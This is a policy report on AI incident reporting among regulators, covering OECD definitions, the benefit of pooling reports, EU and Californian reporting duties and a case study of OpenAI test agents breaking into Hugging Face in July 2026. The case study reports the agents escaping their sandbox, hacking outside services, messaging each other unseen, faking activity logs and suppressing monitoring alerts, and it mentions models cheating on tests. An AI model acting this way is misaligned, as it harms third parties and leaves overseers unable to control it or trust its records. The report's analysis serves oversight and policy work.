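# AI incident reporting and information sharing among many small regulators

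## What has to happen before a regulator notices a failing AI system

AI incident reporting means telling a public authority or another outside body that an AI system has caused harm or nearly did so. Aviation, medicine and nuclear power have long relied on such reports. AI is harder to cover because models are often used far from where they are developed. A general-purpose AI model can perform many tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. Its provider, the company that develops it and puts it on the market, is usually in the United States or China. Its deployers, the organisations that use it in their own work, are hospitals, banks, schools and ministries almost everywhere, and a fault in the model reaches all of them.

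The regulators that might hear about a failing AI system are national, with different laws and very different numbers of staff, and none can give orders to another. A fault can therefore persist for years while each regulator has one or two complaints about what look like chance events.

### Incidents, hazards and near misses

Much of the vocabulary comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that also sets standards for AI policy. Its paper *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, directly or indirectly. Four kinds of harm count: injury to health, including mental health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and harm to property,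 communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to one of these harms but has not yet done so. Hazards include near misses, which are events where only chance or a safeguard prevented harm.

An AI incident is serious if it involves a death, serious harm to health, or another comparably serious harm. Disruption to infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible. Perset and Aranda leave each jurisdiction to judge seriousness for itself, and they acknowledge that small incidents can add up to a serious one.

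The OECD's companion piece, *Name it to tame it*, offers the definitions as common reference points and deliberately leaves regulators free to choose which events they will cover. Their choices differ, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) shows by comparing current definitions. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, counts a near harm as an incident. The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents, in which the harm must generally have happened. California's 2025 law on the most advanced models, SB 53, mostly requires harm too, but it also covers a model that deceives its own developer to escape control, even if nobody gets hurt. So if a safeguard stops a dangerous act at the last moment, the event is an incident under the database's definition and a hazard under the OECD's, and a company in Europe may not have to report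 it.

### From a failure to a warning

For an AI system's failure to be remedied, someone has to notice it and someone has to report it. A body has to group that report with similar ones, and an analyst has to see a pattern. Then an authority has to act, and the warning has to reach those who sent the reports.

A failing AI system is hard to notice because the cause and the effect show up in different places. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) sorts the relevant information by who holds it. The company that hosts a model processes the usage data, the application developer knows what people use the product for, and the effects on people appear elsewhere. If a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can host it, and there may be no single company to ask.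 Automatic monitoring is only a partial solution. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer that can see its model help someone towards a weapon but cannot see what happens afterwards. A labour inspectorate, by contrast, may learn that a hiring tool rejects the wrong people without learning which model the tool uses. Slow, widespread harms are harder still to notice. The paper quotes OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, some 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A health ministry probably could not have arrived at that figure by waiting for reports of separate events.

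Most people who notice a problem tell someone other than the government. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a European Commission poll in which 81% of consumers who had trouble with a product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. Fear of liability discourages professionals from reporting. In one survey, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if courts could not obtain the reports. Wei and Heim add that regulators may prefer not to ask about problems if they expect the answers to reflect badly on them. The law can also delay reports, since both the EU Act and SB 53 mostly require them only after harm is confirmed.

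Reports go unpooled even within one government. According to Wei and Heim, 22 US federal agencies run at least 45 separate requirements to report cybersecurity incidents, some of them duplicates. In the EU, reports about high-risk systems go to national authorities and reports about the largest general-purpose models go to the EU's AI Office, but nobody has a mandate to consolidate them (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*). Countries pool even less with each other. An authority may lack the legal power to send a company's confidential report abroad, and Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, found no reporting duty that requires anyone to combine reports across providers. Regulators lack a hub that receives reports from several authorities,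 pools them and sends findings back.

If the reports do reach a single analyst, the analyst looks for a signal, which in drug safety is a hypothesis. *Paediatric safety signals identified in VigiBase* defines a signal as a possible new causal link between a treatment and an event, or a new aspect of a known link. For AI, the analyst must first recognise that two reports concern the same failure. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022), a paper from the AI Incident Database, classes a new case as a variant of a known incident if it has the same causes, produces similar harms and involves the same systems. To apply this test, the analyst needs the name of the underlying model, but a hospital's report may give only the name of the product the hospital bought.

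Judging reports one at a time also hides how severe an episode is as a whole. Users of the chatbot Grok generated sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak rate of about 6,700 images an hour. Gomez and colleagues estimate that a single image might score two or three on a five-point severity scale while the whole episode scores four or five.

To interpret a count of failures, a regulator also needs a denominator, such as the number of uses or users. Mengesha and colleagues show that a raw count combines how readily people report, how widely they use the system and how often it harms them per use. Entries can also cover very different numbers of cases. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. One entry may describe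 a single death and another a company's statement about a great many users, so the twelve entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments ask model hosts for usage by region, but companies may regard the figures as commercially sensitive, and a small authority with no leverage over the host will probably not get them.

Small authorities are most limited by their size when they have to act. A country with no developer of its own can restrict a product at home or write to the provider, but it can rarely force a change to a model trained abroad. Gomez and colleagues drew up eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response and applied them to ten documented cases. Five cases needed coordination between countries, two needed an alert and three needed neither. The cases were chosen to cover grave risks such as cyberattacks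 and loss of control, so the proportions are a poor guide to incidents in general. They do suggest that a single national regulator will often be too small to respond to a grave incident alone.

Warning the other regulators is the easiest step to omit, because an authority that has solved its own problem has no obligation to warn the others. But if participants hear nothing back, they may leave. Wei and Heim report that some US railways that joined a confidential scheme for reporting close calls later left because they thought it ineffective.

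### An illustration: one model in twenty countries

In a hypothetical example, twenty countries each use the same model 50,000 times a month, and the model fails in the same harmful way once in 100,000 uses. Each country then averages one failure every two months. If people report one failure in ten, each country's regulator can expect one report every twenty months.

A reporting rate of one in ten is not a pessimistic assumption by the standards of medicine. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a British estimate that formal reports covered 10% or less of adverse drug reactions. *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites a review of 37 studies from 12 countries that found a median under-reporting rate of 94%.

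An analyst might wait for a third report before calling a problem a signal, and drug safety has a similar rule. One of the two methods in *Leveraging the Variability of Pharmacovigilance Disproportionality Analyses to Improve Signal Detection Performances* requires at least three reports of the same drug with the same reaction, along with a statistical test of whether the pair is reported unusually often. If reports arrive independently and at a steady rate, the average wait for the third, in months, is three divided by the monthly rate.

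| Arrangement | Expected reports a month | Average wait for the third report |
|---|---|---|
| One country alone | 0.05 | 60 months |
| Twenty countries pooled | 1 | 3 months |
| Twenty pooled, half of them reporting nothing | 0.5 | 6 months |
| Twenty pooled, each with its own name for the failure | 0.05 under each name | 60 months under any given name |

Averages understate the difference. A country alone has about a 2% chance of collecting three reports in its first year, while the pool is almost certain to. The model will have failed around 600 times across the twenty countries in the 60 months a lone authority needs on average to collect three reports, compared with around 30 times in the three months the pool needs. Even if half its members reported nothing, the pool would still collect them ten times as fast as a lone authority.

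Pooling reports doesn't speed up detection if every authority files the same failure under a different name. If one of the twenty calls it wrong medical advice, another a software malfunction, a third a consumer complaint, and so on, a search under any one name finds only one country's reports. Collecting three reports that way takes as long as it would for that country alone. By chance, one name will reach three reports before the others, after roughly 15 months on average, but the luckiest authority would reach three just as soon without a pool.

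Existing reporting systems show both the benefit of pooling reports and the danger of recording them inconsistently. *Haemorrhagic event reporting with concomitant gemcitabine and warfarin* studies two medicines that patients take together so rarely that any one national system would hold too few useful reports. The global database makes the study possible, partly because it codes medicines and reactions in standard terms. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University found that voluntary schemes in American healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) want countries to agree on a format before their national schemes start, so that their reports will be comparable.

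Standard terms have a drawback, though. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), one of the main benefits of incident reporting is that it can uncover harms no regulator thought to specify in advance, and a closed list of categories would lose that benefit.

The example favors pooling by assuming that the model fails equally often in every country. If the fault appears only in a language spoken in two of the twenty countries, the pool receives 0.1 reports a month, and regulators wait 30 months for enough reports to notice it.

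### Design choices, and five questions

Wei and Heim's paper, from November 2025, is the fullest treatment of how to build a reporting system for general-purpose AI. They reviewed nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. From these and the wider literature they drew seven choices that any designer has to make:

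- the policy goal, which may be learning from failures or holding someone accountable for them
- who submits reports and who receives them
- the type of incident: safety, rights or security
- how far the risk must have developed, from a latent hazard through a near miss to actual harm
- whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory
- whether reporters are named, confidential or anonymous
- what the receiver does afterwards, such as sharing information, auditing or taking regulatory action

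The goal of an incident reporting system constrains most of its design. Few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because people who expect a fine do not volunteer their mistakes. The usual model for learning is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs it for the US aviation regulator, and with some exceptions the regulator cannot use the reports for enforcement. The rail regulator later copied this arrangement, also using NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. A good design evidently also needs an industry willing to use it, and Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers, who compete hard and guard their data, will resemble the airlines.

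Mandatory reporting works better for serious harms, provided that the reporting threshold (the degree of harm or risk at which the duty begins) is clear. One study that Wei and Heim cite found that requiring companies to report data breaches to US state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report them even when thieves had also taken the decryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about breaches fell by 13.1%. Mandates seldom cover near misses, which are far more common than serious harms. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and under 1% caused major harm.

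All nine industries operate within one country, under a government that can compel companies to report and tell its agencies to share. Wei and Heim acknowledge that some of the lessons may not carry over to other jurisdictions. When authorities cannot command each other, the question of who receives the reports splits into where the reports are collected and who reads them. That makes five questions to ask of any reporting system that spans several countries.

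1. Who reports? The answer includes whether the law compels them and whether they can stay anonymous.
2. What must they report? This takes in the type of incident, the threshold and the treatment of near misses.
3. Where do reports from different authorities come together? The International Atomic Energy Agency, for instance, generally requires countries to have a national reporting system before they join its international one, so that each country filters its own reports first.
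4. Who analyses the pooled reports? It matters whether the analyst is also a regulator with power to punish, and whether small authorities can draw on skills they lack at home.
5. What comes back to the authority that contributed? No one can oblige a foreign regulator to keep sending reports, so the findings it gets in return are much of its reason to continue.

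## The OpenAI and Hugging Face breach of July 2026: one incident, several regulators

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Nobody had instructed the models to do this. Both companies published accounts, so the facts are fairly clear, but lawyers and officials still disagree about which laws required OpenAI to report the incident.

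OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them. The models worked as agents, carrying out tasks on computers instead of only answering questions. According to OpenAI (2026), the models broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

### Who learned of it, and from whom

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) dates the agents' first unauthorised internet access to 26 May. Late that month, an OpenAI team noticed such access and saw agents leaving messages for each other. The managers who dealt with a related outage on 5 July did not know about the messages. They had the affected system repaired and the tests resumed, but by 8 July the agents were back on the internet. Over the following days, the agents broke into Hugging Face.

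The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset. They entered a customer's application on Modal, another cloud platform, and used four accounts on four other services. The breach also affected OpenAI's own research systems, though OpenAI reports no effect on its products or its customers' data.

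Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without help, as KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* recounts. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but did not say whose agent it was. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and its investigators linked it to Hugging Face the next day. On 21 July, OpenAI notified Hugging Face and made its own role public.

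European Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI had informed them before the incident became public, Euronext reported. The Commission can't have known much more than a day before the public, since OpenAI made the connection only on 20 July. OpenAI also told Bloomberg that it had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities, which it did not name.

Authorities further away had to rely on what OpenAI published. On 31 July, ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency response team, told Thai readers in *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) that the incident had affected more outside organisations than OpenAI first reported. ThaiCERT was passing on an update that OpenAI had chosen to publish. If OpenAI had told only the authorities it dealt with directly, ThaiCERT might have known only what was in Hugging Face's first announcement.

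### The EU: a duty that depends on the model being on the market

Under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (roughly, the most capable models) must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" and, as appropriate, to national authorities. The Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Article 73 sets a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems.

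The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is voluntary and which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines in days for reports under Article 55, which the Act itself doesn't do. A provider has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Each period starts when the provider learns that its model was involved. If OpenAI learned this on 20 July, it had until 25 July to report the breach.

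Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. One concern is that Article 55 applies only once a model is on the market. The model chiefly responsible for the breach was a research model that OpenAI never released, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI described only the research model as pre-release. If the research model had acted alone, OpenAI could reasonably have argued that it had no duty to report the breach to the AI Office.

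The duty to report also depends largely on harm. In a separate incident in May, OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki. They stole nothing, and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm. The Next Web observes that no reporting deadline obviously applies when a model does something unintended that has no concrete consequences. OpenAI did file an EU report on the wiki, but a company with a narrower reading of the law might not have.

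When OpenAI informed the Commission in July, the Commission could not yet enforce these duties because its powers only began on 2 August. It can now require corrective measures, ask a provider to withdraw a model in serious cases, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reports that the unit that uses these powers has 36 people.

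So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. According to The EU AI Act Newsletter, the AI Office relies mainly on what it calls technical compliance dialogues and keeps its formal powers for cases where these fail. The Commission took its first regulatory step under the Act in August, when it sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the US, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

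In November the Commission went back to OpenAI and Anthropic, another large developer, whose models had also broken into other companies' systems. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. Four months after the breach, it was still asking for facts that a good incident report would contain.

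### California: why officials did not require a report

California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

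- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk"

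Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified at a state legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. It clearly fell short on the kinds of incident that require harm, since nobody was hurt and the known damage was far below $1 billion. But the conduct itself was very close to what the legislators had in mind. Their definition of catastrophic risk covers both cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. OpenAI's agents did both, but on too small a scale to meet the definition.

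The provision on deception is harder to apply. KQED interpreted the law as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, read the exclusion more narrowly. The wording supports their reading, because the exclusion covers evaluations designed to elicit deception and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking. Arnold and Llerena were less sure that the agents had deceived anyone, because the public accounts in July did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

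Better evidence came sixteen days after Snow testified. On 26 August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its finding that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs.

That leaves the requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest to meet. They think this breach was a long way from causing mass injury. OpenAI has called the incident a "warning shot" for the world, but a developer could believe that and still conclude that it had nothing to report.

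Arnold and Llerena's broader objection is that the law makes a developer decide whether its model was deceptive, and whether the risk has grown, before it knows if it has to report. Regulators need the report to find those things out. The Office of Emergency Services defended the narrow scope to Mission Local, saying SB 53 isn't meant to collect reports of every cyber incident in the industry. That is a reasonable argument for excluding an ordinary data breach at an AI company, but a weak one for excluding a cyberattack by the AI itself.

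### New York and Illinois: the same definition again

New York's RAISE Act did not apply in July because it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that one has occurred, compared with 15 days in California. But Arnold and Llerena note that New York, California and Illinois (in SB 315) define a critical safety incident identically. Even if the RAISE Act had been in force, then, OpenAI arguably would not have had to report the breach to New York.

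With identical laws, companies can follow one set of rules and officials can compare the reports they receive. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer made this case six days before the company disclosed its role, in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), which praised the three states for moving towards a de facto national standard. The drawback is that if one state's definition excludes an event, the other two exclude it as well.

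Whether the laws covered the event mattered in this case, but shorter deadlines would have made no difference. If every law had applied and the reporting periods had started on 20 July, New York's deadline would have been 23 July, the EU Code's 25 July and California's 4 August. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July, before any of these deadlines.

| | EU duty for models with systemic risk | California's SB 53 |
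|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The provider | The developer; members of the public may also report |
| What they report | Serious incidents, which under the Code include serious cybersecurity breaches | Critical safety incidents, mostly limited to death, injury or catastrophic damage |
| Does the model have to be on the market? | Yes | No |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
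| Where reports come together | The AI Office | The Office of Emergency Services |
| Who analyses them | The AI Office, with advice from a scientific panel | The Office of Emergency Services |
| What other authorities receive | National authorities in the EU receive reports "as appropriate" | The state may pass reports to the federal government and state agencies |

The EU has more expertise to draw on. Its scientific panel has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Arnold and Llerena doubt that American states have the resources or expertise to handle incidents that involve national security. Some state laws also restrict states from sharing what companies tell them about the internal use of models.

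Neither system helps foreign regulators much. SB 53 lets California send reports to its legislature, governor and agencies and to the federal government, but names no foreign authority. The reports are exempt from public records requests. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymized yearly summary for the legislature and the governor. Even if the breach had qualified, that summary could have appeared more than five months later.

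The EU is better placed, at least in law. Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows the EU to share confidential information with countries that have signed confidentiality agreements. A small country would have to negotiate such an agreement before the next incident.

### Does prosecution discourage the next report?

OpenAI's disclosure quickly brought it legal trouble. On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General's Office announced that 15 states were demanding answers from the company (*Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). The coalition said OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

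California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened his own investigation and sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports his allegations that OpenAI misled the public about safety and knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards, which he calls a public nuisance. He wants a court to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the practices. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

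The lawsuit could well lead other AI companies to disclose less. Bonta's complaint uses two of OpenAI's own later disclosures against it. In October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts, and a month later it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Lawyers at other AI companies will have noticed, and some may advise against publishing such findings. Arnold and Llerena similarly argued in July that as long as reporting is almost entirely voluntary, companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet.

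However, OpenAI's disclosure was less voluntary than it looks. Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was reconstructing it, so OpenAI could hardly expect its role to stay hidden. Legal pressure also didn't stop the company from disclosing more. It published its longest account of the breach three weeks after the 15 states wrote to it, and made another disclosure in October, after Bonta had announced his investigation. The lawsuit is too recent to have shown much effect.

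Bonta is also suing over OpenAI's conduct and its promises. If reporting an incident gave a company immunity for the incident itself, a careless developer could escape responsibility for harming others just by filing a report. A lawsuit may also bring out facts that a company prefers not to disclose. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the breach with OpenAI's permission, but they agreed not to examine two questions that a court could ask: how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem.

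The most sensible compromise is probably a narrow safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from some legal consequences if it reports. An early proposal for AI, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), would have shielded developers from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. A narrow version would stop prosecutors from using the report as evidence and might reduce penalties for companies that report early. Prosecutors could still prove the underlying conduct by other means, and victims could still sue. The EU's assurance that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing is weaker, since it doesn't rule out using the report's contents.

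Sharing reports between countries makes this harder. A safe harbour in California does not bind a prosecutor in Iowa, let alone one in another country. If one regulator passes a report to twenty others, the company may face twenty more enforcers. The members of an international network would therefore need to agree, before the first report arrives, on how they may use each other's reports, and companies would have to believe that the members would keep the agreement.

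### GovAI's seven recommendations

In September 2026 GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, used the breach to argue for changes to the reporting laws. Its brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by Zaheed Kara, notes that the public has learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies and the companies their agents broke into. The brief does not list mandatory reports among these sources. It makes seven recommendations.

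GovAI wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses. In this case, such a rule could have given regulators more than six weeks' warning, counting from the first unauthorised internet access on 26 May. It might also have failed, because the people in charge at OpenAI did not grasp what their colleagues had seen and so might not have known there was anything to report.

The reporting burden depends on how "near miss" is defined. METR has found that models routinely try to cheat on its hardest tests. If every attempt counted, companies would file far too many reports for the AI Office's 36 enforcement staff to read. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for less urgent events and allowing companies to combine them, which would limit the number of reports and still reveal a trend.

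The breach provides the strongest support for GovAI's proposal to include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The main model was never on sale, so the EU duty fits it poorly, if it applies at all. California has less to change because SB 53 already covers internal use and the state's report form includes a question about it. The problem with SB 53 is the level of harm it requires before an incident must be reported.

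OpenAI now wants something similar. On 21 August it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It had supported the law only after the governor signed it. Its proposal covers only conduct that could get past another company's security controls and compromise that company's confidential information. That fits the Hugging Face breach but probably leaves out the unauthorised internet access in May, and perhaps the German wiki. Regulators would have fewer reports to read but would miss some early signs.

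GovAI also proposes independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. METR and Redwood Research did valuable work, but OpenAI restricted them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. Its staff had seen irregular activity in May. An investigator with legal powers could have asked what OpenAI knew then and why the tests continued.

This is likely to be the most expensive of the seven, because few organisations can do the work and the company has to open its systems to them. Investigating only the most serious cases would limit the expense. If the findings are shared, one good investigation could also serve regulators in every country where people use the company's models, including regulators that could never pay for their own.

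GovAI also asks for more reliable agent attribution, or ways to tell whose agent did something. Hugging Face knew on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it, but the public didn't learn that the agents were OpenAI's until five days later. With better attribution, Hugging Face could have called OpenAI straight away. Labels that agents attach to their own activity would have been little use, because these agents used stolen credentials and routed some of their traffic through someone else's account. Attribution would have to rely on records that the agents cannot alter, and both cloud companies and AI developers would have to pay to keep them.

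A related proposal would specify what data developers must preserve. When OpenAI repaired its system in early July, the repair happened to clear the agents' message board before the managers in charge knew it existed. OpenAI could still reconstruct events back to 12 May from other records, but a less careful company might not have had them. Such a rule would cost regulators almost nothing until they need the data. Developers would pay for storage and would need limits on how long they keep data containing customers' information.

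The brief includes safe harbours as a pilot, which seems right given how little evidence there is about their effect on AI companies. With a safe harbour in July, OpenAI might have let METR and Redwood Research look at more. But regulators risk giving up evidence they later need. A pilot could start with near misses, where no victim would lose a claim.

Finally, GovAI wants developers to plan how they will fix failures, someone to check that they carry out those plans, and the rest of the industry to learn the lessons. OpenAI's repair in early July shows why a check is useful. The agents had regained internet access by the day OpenAI finished the repair. But a regulator would have had to inspect it within days, using engineers who understood OpenAI's systems, and few regulators have such engineers.

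Sharing lessons takes far fewer resources. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts soon after OpenAI did, so at least three developers had the same kind of problem. The EU does not require them to routinely tell each other what they learned. An authority like ThaiCERT can't inspect a laboratory in San Francisco, so a prompt public account of what went wrong would probably help it more than any of GovAI's other proposals.

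## The European Union's national authorities and the AI Act's serious-incident duty

The only EU duty that might have covered the OpenAI breach is the one on providers of general-purpose models, who report to the AI Office in Brussels. Most AI failures will be more ordinary, such as a wrong credit score or a discriminatory hiring tool. For these, the AI Act relies mainly on national market surveillance authorities, which check whether products on sale comply with EU law. Article 73 sets out what companies must tell these authorities when a high-risk system fails. High-risk systems are used where mistakes can seriously hurt people, including in hiring, credit, education, policing and medical devices.

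### What Article 73 requires

*Article 73*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, requires the provider to report a serious incident to the authority of the country where it occurred. If it occurred in several countries, each country's authority should get a report. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes the Act's definition of a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition doesn't cover near misses. The firm adds that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined.

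The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or that there is a reasonable likelihood that it did. The latest permissible date depends on the harm, and the period starts when the provider (or, where applicable, the deployer) becomes aware of the incident:

- two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a "widespread infringement", which is roughly a breach of people's legal protections that spans several member states
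- ten days for a death, where the provider must report as soon as it suspects a link
- fifteen days for any other serious incident

A provider short of time may send an incomplete report and finish it later. It must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes.

The authority that receives the report has seven days to take appropriate measures. It must notify the Commission immediately of any serious incident, whether or not it has acted. If the incident involves fundamental rights, the authority must also inform the national bodies that protect those rights, such as an equality body or a data protection authority.

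For medical devices, and for certain providers that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws, Article 73 requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights. If an AI diagnostic device misses a tumour, the report goes through the medical device system instead.

### In force, with almost nothing to apply to

Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The EU's postponement of its high-risk rules, described in many summaries, doesn't cover this article. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July (Cobalt, *Digital Omnibus on AI*). The amendment postponed three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems. Those sections now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

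The postponed sections contain both the test for whether a system is high-risk and the deployer's duty to tell the provider and the authority about a serious incident. For now, providers have to report incidents involving high-risk systems, although the rules for classifying those systems do not yet apply. A cautious company might report anyway, but one that did not would have a good defence. Most of the duty will realistically start in December 2027.

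Even then, many systems will fall outside it. Under the Omnibus, the Act covers high-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A hiring tool that private employers started using in 2026 could therefore stay exempt for years. Software changes more often than machinery such as lifts or scanners, so its exemption may end sooner, but providers will have a reason to describe their updates as minor.

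The Commission's guidance on Article 73, due by 2 August 2025, is also late. The Commission published a draft and a reporting template on 26 September 2025, but the final version had still not appeared by the summer of 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* reports that the draft's examples of malfunctions include misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour. The delay has done little harm so far because so few systems are covered, but authorities need the final template well before December 2027, or each may design its own form.

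### The authorities: who exists and who is late

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate at least one market surveillance authority and one notifying authority, which oversees the organisations that certify products. By 17 June 2026, only nine of the 27 had designated both, according to a table kept by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. Twelve others, including Germany, France, Spain, Poland and the Netherlands, had draft laws, announcements or only one of the two authorities. The remaining six, Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece, had designated neither.

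The countries that have decided have made very different choices. Cyprus gave the whole job to its Commissioner of Communications, and Hungary gave market surveillance to a minister. Malta has two market surveillance authorities, Denmark three and Ireland fifteen. A Dutch draft law names ten, and a Latvian government report suggests twelve to fourteen. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) mapped 30 European countries, including three outside the EU, and found 41 market surveillance authorities, which looks low given that Ireland alone has fifteen. It also found that about two thirds of the countries spread the work among existing regulators, while about a quarter concentrated it in one main body.

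Each country must also name a single point of contact for the public and for other governments. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) counted eight such contacts on the Commission's list in March. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* marks three of these as awaiting a final national decision. Some of the gaps in the list are probably administrative, since Cabas Arráiz found authorities named in national law that did not yet appear on the Commission's websites.

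According to the Future of Life Institute, Denmark's law designating three authorities entered into force in August 2025. A year later, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that the country had not yet named a national supervisor and lacked a route for complaints. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. If journalists can't tell who the supervisor is, people who may want to complain, such as rejected job applicants, probably can't either.

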